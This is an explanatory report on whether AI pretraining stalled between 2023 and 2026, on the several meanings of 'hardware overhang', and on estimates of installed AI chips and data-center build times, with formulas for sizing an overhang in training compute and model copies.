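# Installed AI compute as a hardware overhang if pretraining stalls

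## What is a pretraining stall, and has one happened?

Between 2023 and 2025, AI companies ordered chips and data centers worth hundreds of billions of dollars, largely because they expected models to keep improving as more computation went into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. A pretraining stall is a period in which larger pretraining runs are no longer worth their cost compared with other uses of the same chips. During a stall, the chips already installed might stand idle, lose their value or go to other work. If someone then found a better way to train models, the chips' owners could apply it on a very large scale without waiting for new chips and power lines. Writers on AI call this possibility a hardware overhang. How likely it is depends first on whether pretraining has stalled, and in what sense.

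Compute means computing capacity for AI, or the amount of calculation that a job uses. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Accelerators are chips built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A fleet is all the accelerators that a company, a state or the world has in operation.

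### What the chips do

A language model is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of text needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or about 10^26 FLOP. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of chips or more for months. The result is a base model, which encodes a great deal of knowledge but has had little training in carrying out tasks.

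In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes successful behavior more likely. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, OpenAI began around 2023 or 2024 to train its base models on problems that a program can grade automatically, along with fine-tuning on high-quality data. The first results were o1-preview and o1. People call such systems reasoning models because they write out long chains of working before they answer. Post-training is the broader term for all the training a model gets after pretraining.

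Inference means running a trained model to produce output, for customers or for the company's own staff. Experiments are small training runs that never become products, which researchers use to test whether a new training recipe is worth a large one. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described such tests as essential before a company commits to a long and costly pretraining run.

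All of this work competes for the same chips, so an AI company has to compare a larger pretraining run with the other uses of those chips to decide whether it is worthwhile.

### Why a scaling law implies diminishing returns

Researchers measure pretraining by cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. This is the average, over every token in a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the last term depends on the probability the model gives to "chocolate" given the first three words. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average and a probability of 0.25 contributes 1.39, so a lower loss is better.

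Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and researchers call the regularity a scaling law. In its simplest form, loss equals α × C^(−β), where C is the compute of the run and α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. Take β = 0.05, about the value that OpenAI researchers measured in 2020, and set the loss of a run of 10^24 FLOP at 1. Then:

| Compute of the run (FLOP) | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
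|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.000 | |
| 10^25 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 10^26 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 10^27 | 0.708 | 0.086 |

Each row costs ten times as much as the one before and buys slightly less. Between the first improvement and the last, the amount of compute needed for each unit of loss rises about 126-fold. (Real curves flatten further, since no model can predict text perfectly.)

Returns on this curve diminish smoothly from the first FLOP, so diminishing returns alone don't amount to a stall. Companies kept scaling up pretraining for years because small reductions in loss brought large gains in what the models could do. They stop when they judge that the next reduction in loss is no longer worth its price, or that the same money would buy more elsewhere.

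### Three meanings of "scaling is over"

The phrase can describe three situations, with very different consequences for a fleet.

In an absolute stall, larger pretraining runs no longer produce more useful models, either because the loss stops falling or because a lower loss no longer makes models better at anything people want. Chips that a company had set aside for the next larger run permanently lose that purpose, though the company can still use them to serve customers or run reinforcement learning.

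A pretraining stall ordinarily means a relative stall, in which larger pretraining runs still work but yield less than other uses of the same chips. The chips stay busy because their owners switch them to those other uses, and the owners can switch them back when pretraining becomes the better use again.

In a general stall, additional compute isn't worth its cost for any use, whether training, experiments or serving customers. This is the only kind of stall in which one would expect many idle chips, falling rents and heavy losses for whoever financed the data centers.

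An observer who sees only that companies have stopped training bigger models cannot tell these apart. The record of 2024 and 2025 is an example of this.

### The reports of 2024 and 2025

In the fall of 2024, headlines announced that scaling was dead. Companies were reportedly no longer seeing enough return from larger pretraining runs. This could mean that a company's loss was higher than the scaling law predicted, or that the loss matched the prediction but the product was disappointing.

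GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, looks like the second case. It was the largest model OpenAI had trained. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation among the model's developers, records their convention that each whole GPT number means 100 times more compute, so a half-step would mean ten times more. The developers also said that lower loss still meant greater intelligence. Yet according to *On GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned at the release that the model "won't crush benchmarks", and in OpenAI's own risk assessment it scored lower on cybersecurity and autonomy than the company's existing reasoning models. Josh You, an analyst at the research organization Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

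OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. Under the old convention, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5 did. Analysts attribute this to practical considerations rather than to a failure of bigger runs. By You's estimate, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company needed them for customers and experiments. Reasoning training also offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the compute.

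Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI didn't add reasoning training to GPT-4.5 because post-training is hard to scale up quickly. It takes a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and good data that somebody has to design and collect. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's coding models and did not have the time, so it put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model.

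xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the opposite choice, and the outcome is hard to read. Its Grok 4 reportedly had more pretraining data than any earlier model, without being clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result without the algorithmic improvements its rivals had. If that is correct, Grok 4 is evidence about xAI's recipe more than about scale. It is also unclear how large the run was, with estimates ranging from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP.

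The best-known statement of the pessimistic view came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people most responsible for the field's focus on scale. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He still expected more compute to make some difference, but doubted that scaling the same recipe another hundredfold would transform anything. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, disagreed that pretraining was finished. He argued that reasoning training was still in an early phase when progress took relatively little compute, and that pretraining would become competitive again once reasoning training also needed a tenfold increase in compute for each further step.

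Benchmark scores from these years also count against a general stall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks, and finds that the score grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than before. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Companies were getting more capability from their chips while pretraining seemed stuck.

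### The loss curves of 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders had to argue about pretraining without seeing the loss of the companies' base models, which was the quantity that mattered. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki conceded that the numbers would help competitors, but justified the disclosure by the urgency of shared safety measures. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with a curve for the Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised the disclosure but doubted that loss could serve as the basis of a limit.

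OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own codebase, which the models cannot have seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives later figures of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the unreleased model about 48%.

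The evaluation organization METR fitted two straight lines to the loss curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training, because GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years after GPT-4 and its base model was hardly any better at predicting text. Only GPT-4.5 stood out in that period, because of its size, and base models began improving again with GPT-5.3.

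Anthropic's curve also bends, though less sharply. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and was unchanged through Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It reached 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 with an unreleased model that November. On these figures, the loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year up to April 2026 and 0.043 a year after that, roughly twice as fast. The levels can't be compared with OpenAI's because each company tests on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes.

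The direction of the bend deserves more confidence than the exact factor of seven. OpenAI admits that it used a small amount of test text. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which would distort comparisons between GPT-4 and its successors. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and Anthropic's data lend him some support, because Anthropic used different test code and also saw its loss fall faster in 2026.

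### Why a better base model can be a weaker product

The two curves also clear up the puzzle of GPT-4.5. Kaplan's article sets loss beside AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Loss, on the company's own code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
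| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 did but scored 12 points lower on AECI. This is because researchers measure loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning, while AECI measures the finished model. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which suggests that they share a base model or have closely related ones. The differences in their scores arose after pretraining, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning.

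GPT-4.5, a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4o, lowered the loss by 0.028 and raised the score by 10 points. Post-training GPT-4o raised the score by 22 points without changing the loss. The larger run did work, since a fall of 0.028 was more than a year's progress at the pace of the time, but it was a poor use of chips when reinforcement learning was so new and needed so little compute. This is a very clear example of a relative stall, though GPT-4.5 never received comparable reasoning training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the larger base would have helped with it.

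The capability gained from a given drop in loss has also varied since then. OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster in 2026, but METR found no matching acceleration in the capability index.

### Better pretraining or bigger pretraining?

Raschka reads OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued, and would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The main weakness in using these curves to judge a stall is that they are plotted against time. A company can lower its loss with a bigger run, or with cleaner data or a better design at the same size, but only a bigger run needs more chips for pretraining.

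Outsiders disagree about which it was. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On gw's account, OpenAI then ran several scale-ups in quick succession, using compute that had accumulated in the meantime. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact. If it is right, OpenAI largely caused the two-year stall itself, and a small overhang followed.

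The evidence suggests that Anthropic's gains came from better methods. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), METR, which had access to confidential data for a review of the company, was confident that the acceleration in the capabilities of Anthropic's models did not come from faster scaling of training compute. Kaplan likewise credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability.

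A small experiment measured how much pretraining can improve without larger runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of typical public training recipes and datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. Their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than 10^26 FLOP, so the exact ratio may not hold for the largest models.

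In the December disclosures, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. These included some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan also thought it possible for a developer to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A company can therefore want as many chips as it can get even if each of its training runs is modest.

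"Most" allows for exceptions, and the obvious candidates are the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable. In a reply to backslashN, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement is consistent with both having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He gives the example of Fable 5 having taken 3 × 10^26. If the training methods that became available later in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a model of the same quality would now need only 10^26. Nesov expects Anthropic to use the savings to train something bigger. The company has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, several times more than Fable. These are an outsider's estimates, and Nesov had previously expected 6 × 10^27. Anthropic gave security and alignment work as its reasons for the delay, so the delay is not a sign of disappointing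 returns.

### Which stall the record fits

The evidence does not fit an absolute stall, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its predecessors and both companies' losses fell faster in 2026 than before. It fits a general stall even less, because capabilities improved faster while pretraining paused.

The record does fit a relative stall, strongest at OpenAI from the release of GPT-4 in 2023 until the end of 2025, with a shorter plateau at Anthropic. Several causes seem to have contributed: a shortage of chips for a run a hundred times larger, a cheaper alternative in reinforcement learning, and, if gw is right, OpenAI's trouble getting large runs to work. All of these can pass. The shortage eases as new data centers open, and post-training has grown so fast that Transformer already described its cost as becoming comparable to that of pretraining.

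By December 2026 pretraining was clearly producing gains again. It is less certain whether larger runs, as distinct from better ones, were producing them, because neither company has published its loss against compute. You (2025) estimated that the first pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would not come before 2027. If Nesov's guess is close, Anthropic's January run will be among the first at that scale, and a much more direct test of whether larger runs help than anything on record.

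## What is a hardware overhang, and must the chips stand idle?

If gw's account of OpenAI's rapid scale-ups is right, the scale-ups probably didn't depend on idle chips, because moving chips already in use to a different job takes far less time than building a data center.

For a pretraining stall, the relevant hardware overhang is installed compute that its owners could move to a new AI method much faster than anyone could build new capacity. But the phrase is older than today's data centers, and writers have used it for several different quantities.

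### Copies of a finished system

Early uses of the term "hardware overhang" come from an argument about what would delay human-level AI. Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman presented it at a conference in October 2010, and Sandberg summarized it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the obstacle, someone builds the first human-level AI as soon as a big enough computer becomes affordable. The AI takes up nearly all of that computer, leaving no room for a second copy, so further growth has to wait for more hardware.

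Suppose instead that researchers are missing an idea. Computers keep improving while they search for it, so by the time somebody finds it, one human-level AI needs only a small part of the available hardware. Its builder can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that the later human-level AI arrived, the more abrupt the change would be. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes a similar argument from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, who called the result a "massive hardware overhang".

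The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of chapter 14, Bostrom expected faster hardware progress to leave a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so cause a faster intelligence explosion (a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it). People would have less opportunity to respond or to limit how much hardware an AI could access. Small projects, which Bostrom thought less likely to be careful about safety, would be more likely to build machine intelligence first.

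*Superintelligence 6*, the group's summary of chapter 4, gives the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Available hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. A participant in the group objected that developers would already have used any cheap and helpful hardware on the way to human-level AI, so it would be surprising to find much of it unused. This objection is good when a company improves one method step by step and spends all it can at each step. It is weaker after a pretraining stall, when companies have bought chips for one method and the breakthrough comes in another.

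The research group AI Impacts defined the idea in *Hardware overhang* (2018) as a situation in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" when the software for them arrives. If the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a time. This definition covers how many finished systems the world could run, but leaves out how much compute anyone could put into training one.

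### The size of the largest training run

Later writers applied the word to training. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, written after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the machine learning researcher Andy Jones used it for a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but nobody has realized it's possible. He thought GPT-3 could trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months.

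In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Stein-Perlman (2023) found no agreed definition of the term and advised people to avoid it or define it every time. Stein-Perlman thought the best candidate for a shared definition was that an overhang exists "to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up".

*Cruxes for overhang*, by Stein-Perlman for AI Impacts, applies this idea to a government limit on training runs. If the limit suddenly ended, companies might be able to train on far more compute than before, so one can measure the overhang in powers of ten of training compute. A pretraining stall could have the same effect without any law, because companies would keep installing chips while their largest runs stayed the same size.

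### Better algorithms and sufficient hardware

LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than earlier ones did. Its example, from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, is a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, shows why better algorithms matter so much for an installed fleet. In the model, a software improvement applies to all existing compute, while a more efficient chip design helps only with new chips.

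When Stein-Perlman asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considered this definition useless because developers with arbitrarily good methods could train such an AI on very little hardware, so whether the present stock would be enough doesn't matter. One commenter wanted to keep the narrower idea that researchers may be one or a few easy insights away from building human-level AI with much less compute than the largest runs use. This possibility is important, but its likelihood depends mostly on how hard the insights are to find, which researchers can't estimate from the number of chips.

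Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, uses "overhang" even more loosely, for everything that was ready when ChatGPT appeared. This includes an industry making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and a huge quantity of digitized text.

Because "overhang" has so many meanings, two people can disagree about one without noticing that they are counting different things. A company that puts every chip it has into one training run has almost no overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense, since it has no more chips to add. In AI Impacts' sense it may have an enormous one, because the same chips can start running copies of the trained model the day training ends.

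This difference has mattered in a policy argument. Some people concerned about AI risk used to favor advancing AI as fast as possible, so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's hardware to run and no breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of them. Sam Altman took up this argument in 2023, according to *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer that if the hardware is needed for training, it can run large numbers of fast AIs once training ends. They also regard Altman's later rush to build far more hardware as proof that the argument was an excuse.

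### Idle and redeployable compute

None of these definitions requires idle chips. AI Impacts described hardware that people can divert or repurpose, which includes hardware already in use.

Idle compute means installed chips that are switched off or have no work, and using them requires only power and staff. Redeployable compute means chips in use that their owner could quickly move to other work without giving up too much revenue or research.

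Suppose a company wants 100,000 chips for 100 days, which is 240 million chip-hours. If power and staff cost $0.50 per chip-hour and customers pay $3 (both figures are invented), the company would pay $120 million to run idle chips, or lose $720 million in revenue by taking chips away from customers. A company that believed it had found a much better way to train models would probably still accept that loss if the alternative was to wait for a new data center.

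The wait for new chips can be long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the typical lead time for a cluster of about 100,000 chips at one to two years, although xAI finished its Colossus cluster in 122 days. Very large data centers usually take one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion is on course to take four or five. Chips that an owner can reassign within weeks or a few months are therefore available much sooner than new ones.

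A fleet can be fully rented out and still be an overhang. Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that people at several leading AI companies were worried in the spring of 2026 that they had spent too little on compute. Even during that shortage, Newman wrote in May that xAI was unable to make use of its Colossus 1 data center and was handing it to Anthropic, which thus gained a very large cluster that was already built. An owner's freedom to do this depends on its contracts, because a cloud company can't simply take back chips it has promised to a customer.

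Conversely, idle chips may not be an overhang. Accelerators in a warehouse with no electricity supply can't run until somebody builds the substation and cooling, which takes about as long as it would for new chips. Chips that have power but lack fast network links can still serve customers, since a single server or a small group of servers can run a copy of a model. But they are of little use for a large training run, in which thousands of chips have to exchange results continually.

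### Measuring an overhang in training compute

Stein-Perlman's sense leads to a simple formula for the size of an overhang in powers of ten:

overhang = log10(N × P × U × T / F)

- N is the number of chips that the owner can move to the new run.
- P is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s. For an Nvidia H100 this is about 10^15 with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so a comparison has to specify the number format.
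- U is utilization, the share of peak speed that the job achieves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40% when it works backward from known training runs to the size of cluster they needed.
- T is the length of the run in seconds.
- F is the number of FLOP in the largest run so far.

An overhang of 0 means that the chips have just enough compute to repeat the largest run, an overhang of 1 means that they could do a run ten times larger, and a negative overhang means that they couldn't repeat it.

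Utilization differs from occupancy, the share of chips that are rented out. A chip working at 40% utilization is fully occupied, but it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Its owner can't simply rent out the remaining 60%.

Josh You's estimates allow a rough check of the formula. He estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, and Transformer reported that he put the total at around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If each was about as fast as an H100, the formula gives 250,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6), or about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to his 10^27.

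The result depends heavily on which chips one counts. Suppose a hypothetical company has a million H100-equivalents, of which 300,000 are used for research and 20,000 are idle. Its largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP. It is willing to train for 100 days at 40% utilization, so each chip would contribute about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Chips counted | Number | FLOP in 100 days | Overhang in powers of ten |
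|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips only | 20,000 | 6.9 × 10^25 | −0.16 |
| Research chips only | 300,000 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 |
| All chips | 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 |

The company has an overhang even though none of its chips are idle. It could carry out a training run ten times larger than its record by suspending its other research, and one 35 times larger by also shutting down its products. A real company would probably stop somewhere between the two, since each chip it takes from customers costs it revenue.

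Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, so counting the world's chips instead of OpenAI's would add 0.8 to 1.0 to the result. But no company could assemble all those chips for one run, and Stein-Perlman argued that the relevant quantity is how much compute a lab could use if it wanted to. Even a single lab's total is unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in their own clouds, and that it is debatable whether the labs' totals should include the chips running other firms' products on those models. N should include them only if the lab has the right to reassign them.

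By this formula, a stall adds 0.3 a year to the overhang if a company's fleet doubles every year while its largest run stays the same size. The next record run then uses up some or all of the overhang by raising F. A company can also gain almost 0.6 without buying more chips by training for a year instead of 100 days.

F needs particular care when the method is new. Suppose the invented company has tried a successor to pretraining only in experiments of 10^22 FLOP. Its research chips are an overhang of 5 powers of ten relative to those experiments, but only one power of ten relative to its largest pretraining run. The larger figure is how far the company could scale up the new method before it ran out of chips, and the smaller is how far it could go beyond anything it has trained before.

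LessWrong's definition is about efficiency, which can be added to the overhang as an extra term. If a new method achieves the same result with k times fewer FLOP, that term is log10(k). It is better to report it separately, because nobody knows k until someone has tested the method at scale.

### Counting copies

The sense that Sandberg, Bostrom and AI Impacts had in mind calls for another measure, the number of copies of a model that the fleet could run at once:

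copies = N × P × U / (FLOP per token × tokens per second)

Here N is the number of chips available for inference and U is their utilization during inference. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two FLOP per parameter to produce one token. A model with 400 billion parameters then needs 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and a copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If the invented company's million chips achieved 10% utilization, they could run 2.5 million copies. (This ignores limits on memory, which can lower the number considerably.)

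Published estimates of how many AIs could run at once are also large. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) predicts that the hardware used to train the first human-level language model could run millions of copies of it at once. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes a scenario in which hundreds of millions of human-level AIs automate AI research.

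The numbers are so high because training a model takes far more compute than running it, and the gap widens as models grow. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs but could run it on about eight. If so, the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies at once, each able to serve many users. The reader added that a model three times larger takes about three times as much compute to run but about nine times as much to train, because developers also train it on about three times as much text. Training it in the same amount of time would require a cluster nine times larger, which could then run three times as many copies.

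Stein-Perlman replied that people now use "overhang" less often in this sense, but agreed that the mismatch matters. A single training run could produce a model with a capability nobody had before, and anyone with its parameters could then run many copies.

The two measures can also diverge. When OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model instead of enlarging GPT-4.5, it did not raise the record for training compute, but each chip could run more copies of the smaller model than of GPT-4.5.

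## How much AI compute is installed, compared with the largest training runs?

How much a company could scale up a new method depends on how many chips are already running and how many of them the largest training runs need. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold accelerators with the combined peak speed of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

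Not all of these chips were in use, because buyers need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates how many were in use by assuming a delay between sale and first use. A delay of one quarter gives about 16 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025, and two quarters gives about 12 million. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, which favors the higher figure. But the delay can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia sometimes books a sale before the cloud company has the chips, for example when it sells to a server maker.

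The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old by the end of that year. Growth has slowed a little since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated that capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the past year. Extrapolating at that rate gives total sales of about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Epoch AI also notes signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

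Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. For 2022 and 2023 combined, Epoch AI counts about 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia and Google chips.

### Where the numbers come from

Chip companies seldom publish how many accelerators they sell, so analysts estimate the number from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI chips, splits it among chip types using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated average price. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million from the newer Blackwell generation, excluding shipments to China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too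 low.

The other companies' chip totals are harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs from Google's payments to Broadcom and a price per chip, which it infers from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies on outside analysts for Huawei. It is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, which Anthropic uses in very large numbers. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom.

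The sales figures overstate installed compute because they include chips that don't yet have a building or electricity. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little while the stock grows this fast, because few of the chips are old. Leaving out gaming GPUs and the smaller makers of AI chips lowers the count.

Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of what a chip can do, since real jobs depend on memory and communication between chips. An Epoch AI index that accounts for both shows the world's capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6-fold in the year when peak speed grew 2.6-fold. The overhang may therefore be growing faster when measured by how many copies of a model could run than when measured in training compute.

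Epoch AI also counts chips site by site, using satellite images, permits and company statements. Sometimes it infers a site's electrical capacity from the cooling equipment visible from above. Its capacity estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. In March 2026, the sites it had found held 5.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) calculates that this was 26% of the world total, assuming that everything sold by the end of 2025 was running three months later. By September the share had risen to an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but Epoch AI still has only sales figures for the rest.

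### The largest sites

The largest known AI data center in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Two years earlier, the largest known was Colossus 1, with 100,000.

The largest AI data center by electrical capacity is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs it for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. (The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.) Colossus 2 can do more computation than the New Carlisle site with less power, presumably because its chips are more efficient.

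Much larger sites are coming. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. In 2025, Epoch had expected the site in late 2029 or 2030.

### From signature to working chips

A company building a new data center has to secure power, put up buildings, and buy and install chips. Some of this work overlaps, but a gigawatt site usually takes two years or more.

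| Stage | Usual length | What the company could still cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Power request or broad supply agreement | Varies | Nearly everything |
| Construction | About 2 years for a gigawatt site; 2 to 3 years for a very large power plant, if the site needs one | Later buildings, and any chips it hasn't ordered |
| Chip order | About 6 months for tens of thousands of GPUs; about a year for some custom chips | Little, unless the supplier agrees |
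| Installation | A few weeks to 3 months | Nothing, though it can rent out or sell the chips |

The construction and GPU times come from Epoch AI. The custom-chip time comes from a $1 billion Broadcom order that SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December 2025, with delivery due toward the end of 2026. Companies seldom publish their cancellation terms, so the right-hand column is an inference from how much they have committed to at each stage.

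Plans at the earliest stage are the easiest to drop. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", whose developers have asked for electricity without firm plans to build.

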